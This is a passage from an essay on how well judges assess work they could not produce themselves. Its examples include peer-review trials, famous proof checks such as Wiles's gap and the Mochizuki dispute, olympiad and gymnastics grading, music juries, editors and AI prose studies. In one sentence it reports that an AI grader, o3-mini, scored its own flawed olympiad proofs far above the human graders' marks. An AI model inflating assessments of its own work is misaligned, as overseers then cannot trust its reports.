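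The best evidence that ability matters comes from the *BMJ*'s training experiment, because Schroter and her colleagues assigned reviewers to groups at random and counted the planted errors they found, a measure that doesn't depend on taste. On the second paper, trained reviewers found about 40% more major errors than untrained ones. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 trials, the trained reviewers spent only about eight minutes longer per paper. So untrained reviewers could have learned to find some of the errors they missed. But even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and we don't know how many more they would have found with a week to spend on the paper.

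Specialist knowledge also seems to help. In two trials covered by the same systematic review, adding a statistical reviewer improved the final paper, although some of the benefit may have come from having another reader. This fits the earlier finding that *BMJ* reviewers with training in statistics or epidemiology tended to write better reviews.

None of the planted-error experiments compared reviewers who could have done the research with reviewers who couldn't. Schroter's team chose trials about medical records and communication so that people from any part of medicine could understand the papers, and described the reports as straightforward. Many of the reviewers could probably have run such a trial. The team's results therefore mostly show how much referees miss in work at or below their own level.

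## How mathematicians check proofs they could not have found

Mathematics offers better evidence on whether people can judge work they could not have produced, because referees sometimes check proofs of theorems that their whole field had tried and failed to prove. Checking should also be easiest in mathematics. A proof breaks a discovery into steps that a reader can check without knowing how anyone thought of them.

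For example, n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1, because it equals (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2) and both brackets are greater than 1. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this by multiplying out the brackets, though few people would have found them. Unlike in subset-sum, one line here rules out every exception, which trying examples can't do because there are infinitely many values of n.

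In research papers, authors leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, and they use theorems from other papers without proving them again. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full would take several thousand pages. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen quotes, thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof could take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and that it could sometimes take decades.

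### How mathematicians decide that a step follows

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Keith Weber of Rutgers University watched eight research mathematicians think aloud as they checked up to eight short arguments in number theory, a field none of them specialised in. Seven worked in roughly the order Iwaniec described, first identifying the overall structure, such as a proof by contradiction, and then going line by line.

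Between them they considered 225 steps:

| What the mathematician did | Steps |
|---|---|
| Accepted the step at once | 122 |
| Accepted it after finding a reason | 77 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

In 15 of the 77 cases, the mathematician worked out something close to a full proof of the step. In 33 they settled for an informal reason, and in 19 they relied on examples, though in 7 of those the example showed them why the step held in general. One participant had to decide whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. One example doesn't prove the claim, which is true because 3² leaves a remainder of 1 and so does every power of 3².

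Unlike computers, mathematicians check proofs using their sense of what is likely to be true, and they slow down when something looks doubtful. This saves a lot of time, but a false step that looks plausible may get through.

That sense comes from training. Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof. Only six rejected it, two of them for a sound reason. Evidently, breaking work into steps doesn't let just anyone check it. The judge still needs to know enough to see whether each step follows, as Kruger and Dunning would predict.

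Professional mathematicians can disagree about whether even a short argument is a valid proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to the step they objected to.

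Some of this disagreement is about how much a proof may leave out. In Weber's study, one argument went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". All eight mathematicians saw that a standard theorem about primes fills the gap. Five still rejected the argument, with reservations. Weber thinks they struggled because the argument was supposed to be a student's, and they didn't know which theorems the student was allowed to assume.

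Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. For *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), Weber and Czocher showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture, but more than 98% agreed about each of the other three. The participants knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the two unusual proofs.

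### What editors expect referees to check

A referee with a long paper can't give every line the attention that Weber's participants gave to a few short arguments. Mathematics journals also typically use only one referee. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent questions to 27 journal editors, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, six thought referees should check every proof in detail and five thought they should check some. The editors expected referees to spend anything from 5 to 80 hours checking a paper's claims.

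Thirteen people estimated, on average, that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average among editors of top journals was 61%. One editor wrote that almost nothing needs checking if, for example, the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results from lesser-known authors. These estimates are the impressions of a small group, so they don't show how many errors referees miss. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors for *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which also describes checking as surprisingly difficult and notes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

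Geist and colleagues also measured agreement between conference referees. Kappa was 0.78 at one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where most of the main results are theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. These figures count near-agreement as half an agreement, so we can't compare them directly with the 0.33 at NeurIPS. They also reflect referees' opinions of how new and interesting the papers were. Löwe has since co-written a paper arguing that such statistics can't show whether mathematics is exceptional.

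### How much extra readers help

Many mathematicians won't rely on a new theorem until several experts have checked its proof. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit on the grounds that experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways.

Suppose each reader has a 0.6 chance of finding a given error. If their misses are independent, the chance that three readers all miss it is 0.4³, or 0.064, so at least one finds it with probability 0.94.

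Now suppose none of the readers can see a fifth of the errors, perhaps because they all learned the same false lemma, and each reader finds any other error with probability 0.75. Each reader still finds 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of all errors, but the chance that at least one of the three finds a given error is only 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or 0.79.

| Readers | Chance of finding an error if misses are independent | Chance if a fifth of errors are invisible to all |
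|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% |

If readers cannot see some kinds of error, their finding nothing is weaker evidence that a proof is correct. Suppose that, before anyone reads it, a proof has an even chance of containing one serious error. After three independent readers find nothing, that chance falls to 6% if they could have spotted any error, but only to 18% if some errors are invisible to them. A hundred more readers of the same kind would only bring it down to 17%. To lower it further, mathematicians need someone to check the proof in a different way.

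### Wiles's gap

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles of Princeton announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He had worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret. Earlier that year he had explained the part that worried him most to his colleague Nicholas Katz in a course of lectures, and Katz had found nothing wrong.

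The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* sent the manuscript of about 200 pages to six referees, who each took one section, so most steps had only one or two readers. Katz took the section that included the material from the lectures. He spent July and August on it with the French mathematician Luc Illusie, emailing Wiles whenever a line was unclear. Wiles could usually answer quickly, but in late August Katz asked a question Wiles could not answer. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and Wiles's method did not establish one.

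Katz missed the gap when he listened to the argument and found it when he went through it line by line. How a reader checks can evidently matter as much as who the reader is. Katz also showed that a judge can find a flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix. Wiles needed another year to get round the gap, which he did in September 1994, while working with his former student Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The *Annals* published the corrected proof in 1995 in two papers, one written with Taylor.

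### The teams that wrote out Perelman's proof

Grigori Perelman of the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in three papers, about 70 pages in all, between November 2002 and July 2003. He never submitted it to a journal. The conjecture is that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, the space is a three-dimensional version of the surface of a ball.

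Perelman used Ricci flow, a method Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982 for gradually smoothing out a space. Hamilton hoped to prove the conjecture with it, but the flow can pinch parts of the space until the flow breaks down, and nobody knew how to control this before Perelman. Specialists therefore knew the general approach, but Perelman's papers left out a lot of detail. He lectured on the proof in the United States in April 2003 and answered questions, but never wrote a fuller version.

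Other mathematicians wrote out the details of Perelman's proof. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting notes in 2003, which eventually ran to about 200 pages. In 2006 Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a version of more than 300 pages, and John Morgan and Gang Tian finished a book of about 500. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but they could repair all of them with Perelman's methods.

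Writing out a proof is a stricter test than reading it, because the writer has to supply the missing steps, not just agree that they look plausible. Judges who do this also produce part of the work themselves. The three written-out versions of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture gave mathematicians some independent confirmation, though less than it might seem, since Cao and Zhu later acknowledged that they had taken an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes. This checking still left an error in Morgan and Tian's book, which Abbas Bahri pointed out in 2015, and they published a correction that saved the result.

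### Hales's referees and the formal proof

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer code and data. The text reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements, and the computer calculations showed that none of them fills more space than the grocers' arrangement.

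The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify it and had no energy left to continue. Fejes Tóth compared them to scientists refereeing an experiment, who can look for inconsistencies but can't confirm the result. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway.

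The referees struggled mainly with the amount of work, since a computer could do each calculation easily. Their figure of 99% was only an impression, because they had no way to measure how many errors they would have missed.

In 2003 Hales started a project to produce a *formal proof*, which spells out every step so precisely that a computer program can check it. He and his colleagues finished in August 2014. During the project, he and five others published a list of mistakes in the original proof, none of them fatal. People still had to check that the definitions and the final statement expressed the Kepler conjecture, but they no longer had to check the thousands of calculations behind it.

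Writing formal proofs has since become much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company's AI system Claude took eleven days in August 2026 to write the corrected Wiles argument in Lean, a proof-checking program. Buzzard compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Mochizuki's disputed proof

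In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. But for 5 + 27 = 32, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is slightly smaller. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than the product. More precisely, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many examples have c larger than that power of the product.

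Mochizuki's papers used a theory he had developed himself, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which has a large vocabulary of its own. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians trying to translate the argument into Lean, recounts that many outside experts struggled to identify which steps to check. In March 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the proof had a serious gap between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, just before the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture.

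They objected to how the argument measures sizes, which in their reading involves several copies of the number line. In their diagram of how the copies relate, one route leaves a number unchanged, while the other multiplies it by the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on, which is already 11 with five terms. Correcting for this factor would make the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating different objects as the same. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but the dispute continued.

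Project LANA, which includes Hoshi, agrees that the diagram is inconsistent, but its members don't think Mochizuki's argument depends on it. In their reading, he calculates the same quantity in two ways and derives the inequality from the claim that the answers must match. They can't follow why the answers must match. After week-long meetings in 2025 and 2026, they reduced the problem to one equation, which they describe as "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

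As of July 2026, the group had not reached a verdict. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the members don't know whether they have found a real gap or just don't understand the theory well enough. Mochizuki is also working on a formal version, but his April 2026 progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT*, contains only skeletal code for the disputed part.

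*ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, treats Scholze and Stix's 2018 objection to Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture as decisive and says that most mathematicians have moved on. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki has not shown that there are many different structures of the kind his proof needs, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to say there can't be.

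Someone else may settle the abc conjecture first. In December 2026 the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof that he and a colleague found with a lot of help from Claude. He had posted the statements of their results in 41 Lean files, with the proofs to follow. A separate proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki's argument works.

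### What the checkers needed

How hard a proof was to find seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Experts had failed to prove either Zhang's theorem or the Poincaré conjecture, but Zhang's referees took days and Perelman's readers took years. Zhang had adapted a tool that his referees had helped to invent, and he had written out the details. Perelman's readers knew Ricci flow but had to fill in many details themselves. Mochizuki's readers had to learn a new theory before they could start checking, and fourteen years later they still disagree.

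The checkers also differed in how much they needed the author. Perelman's readers did most of their work without him. Katz depended on Wiles to explain unclear lines. An author's explanations are useful only if the checker can judge them, and Katz could, which is how he knew that the last one had failed. Project LANA also sends questions to Mochizuki and discusses his answers, but so far his answers have not given the group a proof of the disputed step.

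So mathematicians can check work well above their own level if they can follow each step and have enough time. Most papers get far less time than these did. The editors Geist and colleagues surveyed gave referees an average of 14 weeks to report on a 20-page paper, and at least one editor expected them to spend only five hours checking whether it was correct.

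## How competition graders and book editors judge

Referees of mathematics papers mostly decide for themselves what to check and how harshly to treat a gap in a proof. Graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, have much less freedom because they work from a *marking scheme*, a written list of what earns or loses points, which they agree on before grading. Gymnastics judges also have detailed written rules, music juries have few, and book editors have almost none. Comparing these groups gives some idea of how much reliable judging depends on explicit criteria.

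### How olympiad graders settle a mark

Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, contestants solve three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a total of 42. The host country provides the graders, called coordinators. The leaders of the national teams and a chair form the Jury, which chooses the problems and approves the marking schemes.

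Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator in both years he describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. They then compare solutions and decide which steps deserve points, which is hard because they haven't yet seen any students' papers.

In 2024 Chen's team graded a problem about a snail crossing a large grid with hidden monsters. The snail goes back to the start whenever it meets a monster, and students had to find the smallest number of attempts that always gets it across. The coordinators described every strategy that achieves the minimum, so they knew roughly what any correct solution must look like. They spent most of a day drafting the marking scheme, but grading nearly all the papers depended on only two of its items, worth a point each. Most papers scored 0, 1 or 7.

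The 2025 scheme fitted students' work less well. Chen's team argued for a long time about a deduction that, as far as he knows, no student ever incurred. The team also hadn't prepared for some mistakes that students made, such as an example that worked except at a single number.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each team's leader and deputy leader mark their own students' papers, and the coordinators mark them independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on a score. Leaders make the best honest case for their students, while coordinators try to treat every country alike. A problem captain keeps the marking of each problem consistent. At the 2020 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, which used a similar system, the chief coordinator stepped in when the two sides couldn't agree. At the IMO, the Jury settles any dispute that remains. No dispute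 came close to needing the Jury in 2024.

The scheme helps least when a student finds a route nobody foresaw. A complete proof still deserves all 7 points, but the coordinators have to check it step by step, as a referee would. Incomplete work is harder to mark fairly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a scoring guide for an AI grader of olympiad proofs that gives 1 point for substantial progress only if the problem's guidelines mention it. A student who gets halfway along an unexpected route could therefore score less than a student who gets halfway along the usual route.

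Graders can't simply rewrite the scheme when this happens. EGMO's *Appeal Committee* rules allow changes only in special situations, with the approval of the Jury's chair and the chief coordinator. The IMO can reward originality with a special prize for an outstanding solution. Iurie Boreico of Moldova won one in 2005 for a very short proof of an inequality. The marking scheme had no points for the proof's elegance.

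Chen usually considers himself lucky if he solves one of the hardest problems in the time students get. So coordinators must often grade solutions they couldn't have found under exam conditions. But they have a correct solution in front of them and colleagues to ask, so their success doesn't show how well they would judge a proof of something nobody else had proved.

### Who graded the AI entries, and how well they agreed

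For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had eleven AI models attempt the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Four experts graded the solutions, with two grading each problem. All four had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for one. The US contest doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the researchers built their own from solutions on a mathematics forum, after checking that these were correct. When a solution didn't fit the scheme, the graders gave it points where they thought it deserved them.

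The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Petrov and his colleagues then asked three AI models to grade the same solutions, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders had given them 0.9. It often awarded points for wrong or unjustified steps. Even with a marking scheme, a grader has to judge whether the solution has proved each step.

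Those models are now long out of date, and a marking scheme does seem to help a more capable grader. In *RefGrader* (2025), Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues had AI systems use reference solutions to write a scheme for each problem before grading. The systems' marks then agreed more closely with human marks, and the systems gave partial credit more consistently. The procedure had several other steps, so the scheme may not explain all of the improvement.

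At the IMO in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points. The contest's own coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its solutions independently and then agree on the marks. In 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), the company sent the model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei also announced full marks for its system. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks.

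*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how often such graders agree. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges each, and the two agreed 90.4% of the time. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs, so they would agree 51% of the time by chance. That makes kappa about 0.80, far above the 0.33 or so for NeurIPS committees.

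If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.904. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. If all of them arose this way, each judge would have passed about 9% of the flawed proofs. Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs, so many of the missed errors must have been in proofs that a judge felt sure about, where asking for a clearer version would not help.

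Agreement is lower when graders have to give partial credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct USAMO solutions to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. Two experts graded the 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7, giving the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. They differed by at least three points on about three solutions. Coordinators at real contests probably agree more often than this, because many papers are blank or perfect and so easy to mark. Meeting with the team leader also gives coordinators a chance to notice what they missed.

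### Gymnastics panels

In gymnastics, the rules list the deduction for each mistake, but judges see the routine only once and at full speed, so international competitions combine several judges' marks. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) describes the method for execution scores in artistic gymnastics. Five judges each give a mark out of 10, and the panel's score is the average of the middle three. Two *reference judges*, hand-picked by the international federation, also mark the routine. If their marks are close to each other but their average is too far from the panel's score, the final score is halfway between that average and the panel's score.

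For example, suppose the panel gives 8.2, 8.4, 8.5, 8.5 and 9.3. The panel's score is 8.47, and it would be the same if the judge who gave 9.3 had given 8.5. If the reference judges give 8.1 and 8.2, and the gap between their average and the panel's score exceeds the federation's limits, the final score falls to 8.31, and each reference judge accounts for a quarter of it.

Mercier and Heiniger found that giving the reference judges' marks extra weight was a mistake. In nearly 79,000 execution marks from artistic gymnastics between 2013 and 2016, the reference judges were no more accurate than the ordinary ones. They were no more accurate in other kinds of gymnastics either, and in some they were less accurate. Adding two more judges makes the panel more reliable, but that doesn't justify giving their marks more weight.

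Judges' errors were smallest on the best routines. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in a companion paper also called *Judging the Judges*, found the same in seven of the eight sports they studied, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping. Their explanation is that a nearly perfect routine contains few mistakes, so judges have fewer chances to miss one.

Picking the winner can still be hard. Vault judges, for example, make fairly small errors, but many gymnasts perform the same vaults about equally well, so a small error can change their order. The finding also depends on the rules defining a perfect routine, so it provides little evidence about judging work that is good in a way the rules didn't anticipate.

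The exception was dressage, in which riders guide horses through a series of set movements. Above the middle of the scale, dressage judges disagreed more as the performances got better. Like the other judges, they have written guidelines and marks for each movement, but Heiniger and Mercier found that dressage judges didn't agree on what deserves a 9. Written criteria help much less when they contain words such as "elegance" that each judge can interpret differently.

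All these error figures compare a judge's mark with the median mark for the same routine, so they measure agreement among judges. If most of a panel misses the same bent knee, the judge who sees it will look inaccurate. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. In one experiment that Mercier and Heiniger cite, gymnastics judges gave more similar marks when they could see each other's. In another, judges gave a routine better marks when they saw it last than when they saw it first.

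### Music juries

The order of appearance matters in music too. In the final of the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, twelve musicians play over six evenings, in an order decided by lot. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that finalists who played on the first evening tended to rank low and those who played on the fifth tended to rank high. Every finalist has to play the same new concerto, written for the competition. By the fifth evening, the jury has heard it many times and may have learned to like it, which could explain the difference.

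A lottery sets the order of appearance, so late performers should be no better on average than early ones, and the order can also be used to test whether a high rank itself helps a career. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, followed the finalists of eleven piano competitions held between 1952 and 1991. They measured later success by recordings and by the opinions of Belgian music critics. Pianists who ranked higher because of a lucky place in the order had more successful careers. The jury's ranking therefore partly creates the success that people might later cite as proof that the jury was right, just as acceptance by a famous journal brings a paper citations.

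Chia-Jung Tsay's *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013) suggests that juries respond to more than what they hear. Tsay took six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten international competitions and asked people to guess who had won. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

| | Sound only | Video with sound | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 29% | 35% | 46% |
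| Professional musicians | 21% | 30% | 47% |

Nearly all the professionals had said that sound mattered most to their judgement, yet they did best without it.

Tsay's experiment can't establish that juries reward people who look like winners. It counted the jury's decision as the right answer, so it measured agreement with juries, not accuracy about music. Three finalists at this level may sound almost identical for six seconds, while confidence and concentration are visible at once and may well go with better playing. When Samuel Mehr and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, they got the same result with Tsay's clips but not consistently with new ones. A more informative test would have other experts rank full recordings without seeing the players, then compare their rankings with the juries'.

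### What an editor adds

Book editors have no list of deductions and no panel to average their opinions, but they can still help writers whose books they could never have written.

Maxwell Perkins, an editor at the New York publisher Scribner's, read the manuscript of *The Great Gatsby* in November 1924. He wrote to F. Scott Fitzgerald that he would recognise the character Tom Buchanan in the street, but that Gatsby was hard to see clearly. Perkins also thought that readers would want some hint of where Gatsby's money came from, and that the book gave too much of his history at once. Fitzgerald agreed, and admitted that he himself hadn't known what Gatsby looked like or did for a living. He then rewrote parts of the book in proof, spreading out Gatsby's past and adding hints about his business.

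Perkins found the flaw by noticing his own reaction as a reader, and left Fitzgerald to work out how to fix it. A referee does much the same when asking for a missing step that the referee can't supply. No proof could settle whether Perkins was right, but Fitzgerald could compare the comment with the manuscript and see what Perkins meant.

Gordon Lish went much further with the stories in Raymond Carver's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981). He cut the manuscript by more than half and rewrote many of the endings. Carver begged him in a letter to stop publication, but Lish's version came out and made Carver famous for the spare style that Lish had done much to create. Carver later published a much longer version of one story, "The Bath", as "A Small, Good Thing". His original manuscript appeared in 2009 as *Beginners*.

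Lish wrote fiction himself, and by this point he was producing work as well as judging it, so his success isn't evidence that people can edit work they couldn't write. The case does offer an unusually good comparison, because readers can now see both versions of Carver's stories. They still disagree about which is better, and Carver doesn't seem to have had a settled view either, since he restored some stories and left others as Lish had cut them.

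### Why famous rejections mislead

People who doubt editors' judgement usually point to books that editors turned down. Twelve publishers rejected the first Harry Potter novel. A reader at Faber dismissed William Golding's *Lord of the Flies* as dull and pointless before Charles Monteith, a new editor there, retrieved it from the rejected manuscripts.

We know about these rejections because the books later succeeded. Nobody collects stories about editors who correctly rejected a bad novel, and we don't hear about good books that every publisher rejected. Even very good editors would make plenty of famous mistakes. Suppose a publisher accepts 30% of the great manuscripts it receives and 1% of the rest. It is 30 times as likely to accept a great book as an ordinary one, but it still rejects 70% of the great ones. If all publishers have these acceptance rates and decide independently, about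 one great book in six will be rejected by at least the first five publishers that consider it.

In the 1970s, Chuck Ross typed out Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the 1969 National Book Award for fiction, and sent it to fourteen publishers under an invented name. All of them rejected it, including its original publisher. If each had had a 30% chance of accepting it, all fourteen would have rejected it less than 1% of the time. With a 5% chance each, they would have done so about half the time. So publishers were probably not good at spotting this book among unsolicited manuscripts, though they may still have preferred it to most of the others. The test used only one book, and publishers' tastes may have changed since it first appeared.

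Later success is also an unreliable test of whether a rejection was wrong, because an editor who turned down a future bestseller may have judged the book correctly but failed to predict its luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose alone, while others were in one of eight separate groups and could see what their group had downloaded. The songs most popular among people choosing alone rarely did badly in the groups, and the least popular rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another.

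Publishers could get better evidence by keeping a random sample of rejected manuscripts and having other editors read them alongside accepted ones, without knowing which were which. This would show how often editors agree, and it would include the ordinary rejections that people don't tell stories about. The closest study is Berg's, of circus managers, though it compared their judgments with what audiences liked.

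### Trained writers and ordinary readers on AI prose

Recent comparisons of AI and human prose avoid some of these problems, because readers don't know who wrote what and researchers record every choice. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 of the writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between pairs of passages, one human and one AI.

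For 30 of the authors, the researchers also ran the test with a version of ChatGPT that they had trained further on that author's complete works. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage. Where the study gives no percentage, the figures are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Readers | Ordinary AI: better writing | Ordinary AI: closer to the author's style | Specially trained AI: better writing | Specially trained AI: closer to the author's style |
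|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General public | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

The two groups disagreed about ordinary AI prose, but both preferred the specially trained AI to the human writers. The trained writers had a professional interest in human writing, which might explain their verdict on ordinary AI prose but hardly their preference for the specially trained AI.

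The trained writers may also have recognised the ordinary AI prose. They liked a passage less when detection software rated it more likely to be AI-written, while the public's preferences hardly varied with that rating. The software flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages and 3% of those by the specially trained AI. But this doesn't prove prejudice, since clichés make a passage both easier to detect and worse. Clichés and similar features explained about 16% of the link between detection and the trained writers' dislike.

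Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported much the same pattern from 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred human writing to ordinary AI prose in 83% of cases, but preferred the specially trained AI in 62%. In interviews afterwards, some had lost confidence in their own taste. Like the earlier experiment, this one used 28 trained writers and 50 authors, so the two may overlap, and it doesn't add much independent evidence.

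Trained writers agreed with each other about the quality of the writing far more than the public did. Their kappa was 0.41 for ordinary AI prose and 0.67 for the specially trained AI's, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among the public. The trained writers had no marking scheme, but they agreed more than NeurIPS committees, which have detailed review forms. People can evidently learn shared standards without writing them down. But agreement doesn't make the standards correct, and writers who attended similar programmes may just have learned the same preferences.

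Researchers could test how accurately readers judge style by including real passages the readers hadn't seen. Anyone who thought an imitation was closer to Marilynne Robinson's style than a page she wrote would be mistaken, or at least responding to a caricature of her style.

There is no similar check on which passage is better written. Sales would favour the public's judgement, since the public buys most books, and literary prizes would favour the trained writers' judgement, since people like them award the prizes. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), relied on the combined verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics, and on time, pointing out that readers still admired Homer after two thousand years. AI prose is too new for the test of time, and the song experiment suggests that early luck could affect which books last.

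A quicker test would be to have members of the public reread the passages over several months and choose again. If their choices moved towards the trained writers' original choices, the trained writers had probably noticed something that other readers take longer to see. If the two groups still disagreed as much as before, it would be hard to say what either group had got wrong.

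## Chess and Go moves beyond the best human players

Chess and Go have a firmer standard than prose because games are won or lost, whereas nothing could settle whether the trained writers or the public were right about AI prose. Programs have also been better than the best human players for about two decades in chess and about one in Go, longer than in any kind of writing or research.

Chess and Go programs are now much stronger than the best human players. Elo ratings measure strength in both games and predict how two players will score against each other. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* gives the chess program Stockfish 17 a rating above 3,600, while the best human stood at 2,839 in August 2025. With those ratings, the human should expect about 1.2 points from 100 games. In Go, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human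 has passed 3,900, and the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The best human would win about one game in 1,600. These figures are rough because programs this strong get their ratings by playing other programs.

A win is good evidence of a player's skill, but it reveals little about the quality of any single move. You would need about 10,000 games after each move to show by play alone that one wins 52% of games and another 50%. In practice, people check whether a move was good with an *engine*, a program that estimates each side's chance of winning. The question here is how well they could judge the move before they saw the result or an engine's estimate.

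### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo stopped playing around a group of its stones at the bottom of the board and played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players often do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which by traditional thinking gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

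One commentator called the move very surprising, and another said he had thought it a mistake. The professional Michael Redmond at first took it for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*. A poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016), a forum thread from that day, repeated a rumour that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but wasn't sure it was this one. Lee left the room, came back, and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply, so he at least took the move seriously.

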